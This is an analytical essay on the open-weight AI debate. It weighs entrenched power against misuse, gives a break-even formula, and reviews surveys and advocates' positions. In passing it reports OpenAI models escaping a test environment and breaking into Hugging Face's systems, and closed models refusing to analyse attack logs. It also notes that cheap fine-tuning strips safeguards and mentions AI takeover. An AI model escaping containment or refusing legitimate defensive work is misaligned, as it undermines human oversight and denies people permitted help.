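# How arguments over open-weight AI release rank the harms of concentrated power against the harms of misuse

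## Open-weight release and the two harms in dispute

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, modify and run. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France publish models in this form. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet. People have argued for years over whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models. Most of the argument involves two fears. One is that a few companies or governments will control AI and use it to dominate everyone else, and the other is that criminals, terrorists or hostile states will use freely available models to attack people. Publishing weights gives more people access to capable AI, which ought to make domination harder and attacks easier. People's views on release therefore often depend on which harm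 they think would be worse, though few say outright which one that is.

### What publication permits

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Finding the right weights is expensive and difficult, but as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out, anyone who obtains the finished weights has the model without needing the resources to develop it. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the events described below, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is far too big for a home computer, but a company that rents out AI chips can easily handle it, and seven such providers were already selling access to K3 through a single online marketplace on the day the weights came out.

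Someone who holds the weights can run the model in private and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its records. The same technique removes safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from training and is stored in the same weights as everything else. Further training on examples of compliance gradually removes that tendency. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one highly capable Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

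"Open weight" is a narrower term than "open source". CSET describes a spectrum on which some developers also publish training data and code, while others publish only the weights, often under a licence with conditions. Willison notes that K3's licence, for example, requires a business selling access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Such a condition can restrain a cloud company but does little to stop a criminal.

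A closed model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and change the safeguards at any time. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department cancelled the restrictions after three weeks, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). People worried about misuse can cite the episode as proof that hosted models can be switched off, while those worried about concentrated power will notice that one letter from one department was enough to cut off every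 customer.

Published weights have no such switch. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have made or repair them if testers discover a dangerous ability a month later. The House Homeland Security Committee observed that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Supporters of open weights do not dispute this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter discussed below, accepts that a released model is beyond its developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

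A company cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. This seems to favour waiting, which keeps both options open. The argument weakens if power concentrates in the meantime and becomes very hard to take back, because then the effects of waiting are irreversible too.

Closed models also leak. The letter's signatories point out that attackers can breach them. Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities more slowly through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this to American models on a large scale. So the comparison is between releasing a model openly, which nobody can undo, and keeping it closed, which controls access imperfectly.

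### Two ladders of harm

"Concentration of power" and "misuse" each cover harms ranging from nuisances to catastrophes.

Centralization harm is harm that results from only a few actors holding AI capability. The mildest form is vendor lock-in, in which a business builds its operations on one company's model and cannot leave without losing what it has built. Market dominance is slightly more severe. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, already describes the leading closed laboratories as a duopoly by revenue. Mass surveillance is worse still, with a government or company using AI to watch a whole population and punish dissent. The most severe form is entrenched rule, in which power is so concentrated that the people subject to it can no longer remove it. A dictatorship might entrench itself through permanent military superiority, or a small group might do so by using advanced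 AI to seize a state, which researchers call an AI-enabled coup.

Misuse harm is harm done by people who use AI to attack others. It ranges in severity from fraud to cyberattacks to an engineered pandemic. US government testers asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, from hijacking webcams to running romance-investment frauds. The model complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly every request, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with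 widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

There is less evidence about the more severe harms. Lock-in, scams and bank breaches have happened, and investigators can measure the damage. Permanent AI-backed dictatorship and AI-designed pandemics are forecasts, and people who agree on how terrible they would be can still disagree greatly about how likely they are.

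Debaters often compare a severe form of one harm with a moderate or mild form of the other. CSET quotes two examples from the earlier debate. Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of open models, put the short-term dangers of proprietary systems that control what people read and watch "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse. He was comparing a moderate harm of centralization with the most severe harm of misuse, and by calling the catastrophe "imagined" he discounted it as unlikely without saying how bad it would be. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued that releasing some future models might carry risks "sufficiently extreme" to outweigh the benefits. This compares the most severe harm of misuse with benefits in general, and the quoted passage doesn't mention dictatorship. In another case, the 2026 industry letter discusses lock-in, dependence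 on a few providers and cyberattack, but not biological weapons.

These mismatches can make people seem to disagree when they don't. The same person can believe that permanent dictatorship is worse than a ransomware attack and that a pandemic is worse than an expensive software contract. Only a comparison between harms of similar severity, such as a pandemic and permanent dictatorship, shows which kind of harm someone thinks is worse.

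The ladders also do not correspond neatly to policies. Closed models are usually blamed for lock-in, but the House Homeland Security Committee fears it from open ones. In its account, Chinese developers offer cheap open models to win customers, tighten the licences as adoption grows, and leave American companies dependent on suppliers who answer to the Chinese government.

### The four camps

Open-weight advocates, who include chip makers, start-ups and many academics, argue that society can manage misuse and that wide access is the best protection against a few companies controlling AI. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly sell access to closed systems, and some warn that attackers or authoritarian states will exploit the strongest ones. Defensive-accelerationist (d/acc) writers want to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating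 power, so that the choice between the two harms becomes easier. Many safety researchers, who study how AI could cause disasters, add a third harm, AI takeover (or loss of control), in which AI systems themselves gain control against human wishes.

The camps overlap and are divided internally. OpenAI, a frontier laboratory with mostly closed products, signed the letter in favour of open weights. Yet Dean W. Ball, its head of strategic futures, had warned that if open models came to dominate, the result might be "full AI communism" (quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Amodei did not sign, but agrees with much of the letter and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. CSET found a similar split among people who put safety first. Some oppose open models because attackers can strip out the safeguards, while others favour them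 because more people can find and fix the flaws.

Companies on both sides also have a financial interest in the dispute. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and closed laboratories gain when governments scrutinise their open competitors. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" and thought it was mostly about money and market power, according to The Decoder. Padilla may well be right about motives, but an interested party can still make a sound argument, so readers have to check the reasoning either way.

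### July 2026

This dispute came into the open during one fortnight in July, which serves as the running case below. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July according to Fortune (2026), or 17 July according to Scientific American. Moonshot claimed that the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it cost much less to use. K3 was billed as open, but its weights were not yet available to download, and customers used it through Moonshot's servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the page for the future download, carried a countdown to 27 July.

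On 20 July, before the countdown ended, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that officials were again considering curbs on Chinese open models. The administration had considered several such measures in 2025. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that in effect cuts off American access without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who favoured light regulation had blocked all of these measures, but some of those officials had since left. Sacks, who opposed the curbs, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

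The industry letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, followed on Friday 24 July. Its signatories urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

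Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei replied on Monday 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that it wanted chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* confirms the date. Moonshot published K3's weights the same day. Until then, officials had been discussing a model that Moonshot could still have withheld.

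### US policy since July

The United States has not banned open weights, and federal policy since July has favoured American open models while treating Chinese ones with growing suspicion. The support for American models predates K3. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open models to become a leading choice worldwide.

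The same month, the White House settled a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It leaves out open models, and its text bars any reading that would restrict them once released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That exemption may not last. The Daily Signal published *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) on the same day. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework in mid-October, which has made it hard for outsiders to judge the details.

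Chinese models are the subject of a separate dispute. Congress had already restricted government use of DeepSeek's AI in the defence law for fiscal year 2026. Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that a wider ban on Chinese open models was still under consideration in late August. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had imposed no broad ban and had added no Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation. Two narrower proposals were then before Congress. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, and a section of the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would do the same for the Defense Department, including models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning or distillation.

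On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published their joint report. They found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, much of it hard to track, and no American open model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Their recommendations begin under the heading "Build the American Alternative".

Some observers have tried to infer priorities from these decisions. When the White House left open models out of its August framework, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Chan was comparing fears about market power and foreign competition, and did not mention attackers.

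## How to infer an unstated severity ranking

Chan used the White House's decision to infer what it feared. This kind of inference requires guessing what effects the decision-maker expected. Someone who supports publishing a model's weights may think a permanent dictatorship would be worse than an engineered pandemic. Or they may think the pandemic would be worse, but that publishing this particular model would hardly make one more likely. A short calculation shows what a reader needs to know to tell which view the person holds.

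### The break-even ratio

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of one model. Publication raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe by an amount Δm. It lowers the probability of entrenchment, or entrenched rule, by an amount Δc. Let S_m stand for how bad the misuse catastrophe would be if it happened, and S_c for how bad entrenchment would be. Publication then adds an expected harm of Δm × S_m and removes an expected harm of Δc × S_c. Open models have other benefits, such as lower prices and easier research, but leaving those aside, release comes out ahead when

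Δc × S_c > Δm × S_m

and dividing both sides by Δc × S_m gives

S_c / S_m > Δm / Δc

The left side is a value judgement about how many times worse entrenchment would be than the misuse catastrophe. The right side is the break-even severity ratio, at which release would add as much harm as it removes, and it depends only on beliefs about what release would do.

In an example with invented numbers, release raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe by 1 percentage point and lowers the probability of entrenchment by 0.2 points. The break-even ratio is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, so release makes sense only to people who think entrenchment is more than five times as bad as the misuse catastrophe. If release lowers the probability of entrenchment by 2 points instead, the ratio is 0.5, and release makes sense even to some people who think misuse is the worse harm. Someone who thinks entrenchment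 is twice as bad will oppose release in the first case and support it in the second, even though only their estimate of Δc has changed and not their values.

So a position on release reveals a ranking only to a reader who also knows what probabilities the person has in mind. Even then it sets only an upper or lower limit on the severity ratio, and sometimes the limit is too loose to show which harm the person thinks is worse. With the same invented numbers:

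| Break-even ratio the person believes in | If they support release | If they oppose release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | They think entrenchment is more than 5 times as bad as misuse | They think entrenchment is less than 5 times as bad, so they could rank either harm higher |
| 0.5 | They think entrenchment is more than half as bad as misuse, so they could rank either harm higher | They think entrenchment is less than half as bad as misuse |

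Severity rankings are easiest to infer from people who hold a position even though they think the probabilities count against it. A supporter of release who admits that it would help attackers more than it would hinder would-be dictators must think dictatorship is worse than misuse. People who believe the probabilities also favour their side reveal much less about how they rank the harms.

All this assumes that release makes entrenchment less likely. If Δc is zero, release adds a risk of misuse without reducing the risk of entrenchment, and no ranking can justify it on this ground, however bad dictatorship would be. If Δc is negative, release makes both harms more likely, as could happen if a government downloaded the model and used it to watch its own population. Likewise, if defenders gained at least as much from a published model as attackers did, Δm would be zero or negative, and fear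 of a pandemic would be no reason to withhold the weights.

Δm and Δc are marginal effects, so an overall forecast cannot replace them. Someone might put the chance of an AI-backed dictatorship at 20% and still think that publishing one model would not change it, perhaps because the dictator's opponents would have no chips to run the model on. The effects also depend on whether the argument is about one model or a general policy, because a lasting custom of publishing every strong model might considerably affect who holds power even if a single release barely does.

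The calculation doesn't work for anyone who treats a harm as infinitely bad. If permanent dictatorship is infinitely bad, even the smallest positive Δc justifies release. Taking the same view of human extinction from an engineered virus rules out release for any positive Δm. The formula gives no answer to someone who holds both views.

### Adding a third harm

AI takeover adds another term. Let S_t be its severity and Δt the change in its probability that release causes. Release now comes out ahead when

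Δc × S_c > Δm × S_m + Δt × S_t

and the break-even value of S_c / S_m becomes

Δm / Δc + (Δt / Δc) × (S_t / S_m)

To continue the invented example, let Δm be 1 point and Δc 2 points, and suppose that takeover would be four times as bad as the misuse catastrophe. The break-even ratio was 0.5 without takeover, but it rises to 2.5 if release also raises the probability of takeover by 1 point. The person who thinks entrenchment is twice as bad as misuse now opposes release. An observer who knew about only two of the harms might wrongly conclude that this person thinks misuse is worse than entrenchment.

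Release could also make takeover less likely, for instance if outsiders found and fixed flaws in the model. If publication lowered the probability of takeover by a quarter of a point, the break-even ratio in the example would fall to zero, because the reduced risk of takeover would offset the added risk of misuse. Some safety researchers mainly compare these two risks, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, has given estimates for the comparison. Their views on release may therefore be weak evidence of how they compare dictators with terrorists.

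### Signs of a ranking in the wording

People in this dispute rarely give numbers for S_c and S_m, so readers have to infer the ranking from how they argue.

One sign is which harm a writer calls permanent. A writer who describes dictatorship as permanent and a pandemic as something countries recover from probably thinks dictatorship is worse, since much of a dictatorship's harm depends on how long it lasts. This sign applies only when "permanent" describes the harm itself. A writer who stresses that publishing weights is permanent is making a point about the policy.

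Writers also choose which harm gets the worst-case example. If an article illustrates misuse with a pandemic and centralization with an expensive software contract, its author has probably thought harder about how bad misuse could get. The industry letter doesn't mention biological weapons, which is a milder imbalance in the other direction.

Where a writer places the burden of proof can be a better clue to their ranking. Some writers would let companies publish a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while others would require the company to show first that it is safe. Because there is little evidence about the most severe harms on either side, the default will settle many cases, and people tend to choose the default whose mistakes they find easier to accept. This clue is still ambiguous, since someone may put the burden on the company only because a release cannot be reversed.

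Grammar can also indicate which harm a writer ranks higher. A person could believe everything in both of these invented sentences: "Although open models will help some criminals, we cannot let three companies control AI" and "Although three companies should not control AI, open models will help criminals." But each writer concedes one harm in the subordinate clause and puts the harm they want someone to act on in the main clause. The industry letter's signatories similarly concede that modified copies of a released model are hard to trace, then argue for release anyway.

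Each of these signs is weak on its own, but they become more convincing when several point the same way, especially in texts that one person wrote for different readers.

### What can look like a ranking

Readers most often mistake a judgment about probability for one about severity, as with LeCun's remark about an "imagined catastrophe". People who give a harm little space may think it unlikely or easy to prevent, rather than minor.

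Tractability, or how easy a harm is to reduce, can mislead in both directions. A writer might focus on concentrated power because good security can handle attackers, or focus on attackers because nobody knows how to stop power from concentrating. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. One called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", but the panel's estimates suggest little difference in tractability between the two harms. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, first if current practices continued and then if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. With precautions, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 18% to 11% for power centralization, a drop of roughly two-fifths for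 each. This is only weak evidence about tractability, because the survey did not ask about it directly and, as Saeri and colleagues caution, higher starting estimates have more room to fall.

Political risk also affects which harms people emphasize. An official can safely warn about terrorists, but one who fears that their own government might misuse AI has reasons to keep quiet. Similarly, a company has a reason to stress whichever harm suits its business, whatever its executives privately think. The influence of audience is harder to correct for, because the same researcher may sincerely talk about bioweapons to a homeland security committee and about monopoly to a room of start-up founders. Statements against the speaker's own interests, such as a closed laboratory's warning about its own power, are better evidence.

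### Concern mixes severity with probability

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask everyone the same question, but most have asked about concern. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of these, 1,345 rated eleven scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. "Substantial" or "extreme" concern was chosen by 73% for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and by the same percentage for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations.

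These similar ratings for misuse and centralization do not show that respondents consider the two equally severe. Suppose one researcher thinks dictatorship would be ten times as bad as an engineered epidemic and a tenth as likely, while another thinks the two are equally bad and equally likely. Both could reasonably give the two scenarios the same rating, although they disagree about whether one harm is worse. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the results cannot separate these reasons.

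The problem is easier to see in a smaller survey of the American public. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how 403 people rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. On average, misinformation came first, scams and manipulation of individuals second, and authoritarian control third. The order of the top three may be partly chance, but participants were at least about as concerned about scams as about authoritarian control. Few people would consider being scammed as bad as living under a dictatorship, so participants probably rated scams highly because they had already encountered them or expected to. Participants also rated authoritarian control above "concentration of power", which came outside the top four, even though concentrated power could lead to authoritarian control. The ratings therefore also depend on which stage in a chain of harms the question names.

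Travis M. also found that people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others, and that a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A high rating for authoritarian control may therefore show mainly that the person is worried about AI in general. To learn the person's priorities, a researcher would have to compare their ratings of different risks.

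Asking people to pick one worry makes them compare harms. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 10.6% named malicious use, 3.9% named power concentration and 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and steering them towards extinction, and an open question avoids suggesting answers. But people's biggest worry still depends on how likely they think each harm is, and the team had to sort the replies into categories afterwards. Their sample reply for malicious use complains of "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", but the mention of armed forces and corporations could equally illustrate a fear of concentrated power.

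A recent poll has the same overlap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The first category includes both dictators and terrorists, so the result does not rank one above the other.

A survey's wording and choice of respondents can also make misuse rank higher. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. Asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. A question about threats to a country naturally brings foreign enemies to mind before that country's own government. Asked which uses of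 AI should be off limits, respondents gave the least support to banning mass surveillance, although 52% still backed a ban.

### Surveys that come closer

Saeri and colleagues did ask experts to rate severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Under current practices, weapons and cyberattacks received a mean of 3.49 and power centralization 3.47. When the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralization. Misuse ranks slightly higher on both measures, but the margins are too small to mean much.

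Even this measure of severity includes probability, because the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each outcome was over five years, rather than rating how bad each harm would be if it happened. The mean therefore rises when a bad outcome becomes more likely as well as when it becomes worse. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the two averages come from partly different groups. The definition of power centralization also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than entrenched rule.

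The scale also fixed part of the comparison. Its catastrophic level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An expert who expected either kind of catastrophe had to record it at the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. If so, lock-in would be about a hundred times as bad as a misuse catastrophe that only just qualified, a ratio far above the break-even ratio of 5 in the invented example. The result that looks most like an expert verdict on severity therefore depends heavily on where the researchers placed democratic collapse and lock-in on the scale.

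A better design asks about probability and severity separately. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has two sliders for each scenario, one for its likelihood in the next decade or two and one for its impact on society. This would make it possible to compare severities, but the scenarios don't quite match the harms in the open-weight debate. In the "dystopia" scenario, advanced AI itself overthrows governments and imposes a regime most people would reject, so the item measures fear of AI takeover more than fear of a human dictator. The impact slider also stops at "Catastrophic", so someone who thinks one catastrophe is ten times worse than another may have to put both at the end of the scale.

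Other researchers fix the size of the harm and ask only how likely it is. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of experts and forecasters, did this in May and June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 5% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2050. The median expert also gives roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040. Nobody asked the experts which outcome would be worse. The second forecast also covers more than entrenchment, because countries can recover from authoritarian government. Both figures describe the world as a whole, so neither measures how much publishing a model would change the risk.

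Tkeshelashvili and colleagues came closest to asking for a break-even point when they asked what chance of catastrophe respondents would accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. For 35% of respondents the limit was below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. These limits imply severity ratios. If accepting the risk guaranteed leadership, someone with a 1% limit must think catastrophe about a hundred times as bad as losing those benefits, and someone with a 20% limit must think it five times as bad.

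Of the 56 people who gave both a limit and an estimate of the actual risk by 2050, 45% put the risk above their limit and another 16% put it in the same range. But AI leadership is a poor proxy for avoiding entrenchment, because some respondents may have seen American leadership as protection against rule by a foreign dictatorship and others as one more concentration of power. A better question for the release dispute would be how much extra risk of a mass-casualty attack people would accept for a stated reduction in the risk of permanent dictatorship.

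## Open-weight advocates: misuse as manageable, concentration as structural

The companies that signed the industry letter of July 2026 argue that open weights reduce both the risk of an attack and the concentration of power. They therefore did not have to say how much extra risk they would accept in return for less concentrated power. Other advocates of open weights do see a trade-off, and some of them fear a far worse kind of concentration than the signatories describe.

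### The July 2026 letter

Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter was "clearly an argument designed to counter" any government instinct to restrict open models on safety grounds. Microsoft and its co-signatories first published the letter with 25 names, including Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download.

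The signatories begin with open-source software, whose pioneers challenged the belief that companies had to keep tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories say the United States faces a similar choice about AI. They argue that open weights let a hospital or start-up avoid paying top prices for every task, keep control of its data and switch suppliers, and that competition keeps the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". This part of their case is economic, and the harms it describes, lock-in and market dominance, are among the milder harms of centralization.

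The signatories then concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but answer that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to them. A company could meet that need by giving defenders access to a closed model, so the argument supports publishing weights only if defenders can't count on that access. Hugging Face ran into this problem the same month, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. Closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

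The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe either, because attackers can breach or misuse them and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They say concentration compounds the risk from closed models by creating single points of failure, parts whose breakdown brings down everything that depends on them. They set this risk against misuse of open weights, but never estimate how much extra misuse open release might cause.

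This step turns centralization into a safety problem. A government that cared only about preventing attacks would still have a reason to support open weights if it accepted the argument. In the break-even calculation's terms, the signatories write as if Δm were zero or negative and Δc positive, which would favor release whichever harm is worse. Their support is therefore almost no evidence of which harm they consider more severe. They concede the risk of misuse before arguing about concentration, but this is only weak evidence that concentration worries them more. Microsoft's final list of signatories ranges from chip makers to Spotify and DoorDash, so the group may not share a ranking.

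The argument is most plausible for cyberattacks, because a defender with the same model can find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it. The signatories make specific claims about defence only for cyberattacks, and they mention no mass-casualty case, such as the engineered virus that Anthropic's chief executive raised in his reply. This omission matters because the signatories avoid a trade-off only if open weights do not increase misuse overall. Even one type of attack that favoured the attacker and killed millions could bring the trade-off back.

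Other supporters of open weights do discuss that case. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that publication would make mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open model had reached this point, but he expected one to. Someone who accepts such a rule must think that enough misuse could outweigh the harm of concentrated power, but could still rank either harm higher.

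The signatories want the government to hold back from early restrictions, expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for fraud, where officials can see the damage and respond, but works badly for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, unless a dangerous test result counts as a demonstration, which the wording leaves open. The letter also argues against prohibition without addressing whether developers should have to test a model before they publish it, so a company could sign it and still support mandatory testing.

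### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI companies Databricks and Perplexity, concedes much more about misuse. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks, biological weapons and "other civilizational dangers". He calls the question of how AI's power gets distributed "just as important" as keeping it away from bad actors.

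Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers protested and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide. He expects companies to keep making such decisions for everyone else, because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own discoveries.

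Konwinski's ranking is easier to infer than the signatories' because he names severe misuse and gives concentration equal weight. But "important" mixes severity with probability, as the survey questions about concern did. The concentration he describes in most detail is a handful of companies deciding who may do research, which is far milder than a biological attack. He probably gives the two equal weight either because he thinks concentration is much more likely, since he believes it is already happening, or because he expects it to lead to something worse. His comparison of AI with railways and electricity, which he says reordered whole societies, fits the second reading. It is fairly clear that he considers the two comparable concerns, but much less clear which he would consider worse if it happened.

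He wants a research commons rather than "openness at all costs". In this institution, academic and industry researchers would share frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models, and public and philanthropic money. He admits that its budget could not match those of the largest laboratories, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to methods the laboratories overlook.

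This policy fits an equal ranking well, because a commons could spread power without always making dangerous models available to attackers. It might, for instance, let vetted researchers study a model while keeping the weights private. Konwinski does not propose this and may well dislike it, since vetting is a form of permission. He praises the people who kept the internet "permissionless" and warns against a research frontier that people need permission to enter. His ranking alone does not determine what the commons should do with a model that could help build a biological weapon.

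### Concentrated AI as a threat to liberty

Advocates of an older, more political case for openness fear rule by whoever holds the strongest AI. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote an influential version of this case in July 2023. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

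Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build such a computer. A regulator who insists on guaranteed safety must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow them only a restricted service. The developer's staff will still have the full model, as will governments and large companies that can afford to train their own, and criminals who steal a copy. These groups can use their models to build better ones, so their advantage grows, and eventually they could become more powerful than any state. Howard thinks history shows that only violence undoes such large differences in power, and he fears that AI surveillance could make even violence ineffective.

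Howard considers two futures. If AI's abilities level off, licensing would be unnecessary and would give established companies some unfair protection, which he says "we can live with". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing could lead to the destruction of society. Misuse would also be most dangerous in the second future, so he is comparing severe harms with severe harms, which makes his argument more informative than LeCun's mismatched comparison.

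Howard probably considers entrenched power at least as bad as a misuse catastrophe. He writes that concentration may be impossible to undo, draws his worst-case example from it, and puts the burden of proof on people who want to regulate. It is less clear whether he considers entrenched power worse. He warns against "a cure which is worse than the disease", but he also thinks restrictions would not work, because weights are so easy to copy or steal. Someone who believes that restrictions barely reduce misuse can oppose them under almost any ranking of the two harms.

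Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. He would hold people liable for the harm they do with a model, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure the equipment attackers need, such as machines that print DNA. This follows from his premises if society has time to build those defences. He thought it did, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance that transformative artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043. Progress since then has made that forecast hard to defend. Faster progress weakens his case for taking time over regulation, but it also makes the danger of concentrated power more urgent if he is right about that danger.

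More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* later in 2023. They acknowledged that malicious actors could abuse open models, replied that the same was true of proprietary ones, and called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They made a milder claim about concentration than Howard did, warning that hasty regulation could concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. Like the signatories of the 2026 letter, they presented openness as a route to safety, so their statement gives little basis for inferring how they ranked the two harms. They said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. They agreed on broad access, more public scrutiny and lower barriers for new developers, but did not propose a rule for any particular release.

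*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay published on the blog Windows on Theory shortly before the industry letter, credits the survival of American democracy to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and concludes that no party should have "a monopoly on intelligence". This principle requires several centres of power, but not that everyone can download the weights. Five competing laboratories, supervised by courts and an elected government, might satisfy it. An advocate who defends open weights on grounds of liberty has to show that such an arrangement would be too easy to capture.

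### Resilience instead of restricted access

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who signed the Mozilla statement, and Sayash Kapoor support a similar policy for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, while people remain in control of it. They reject "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

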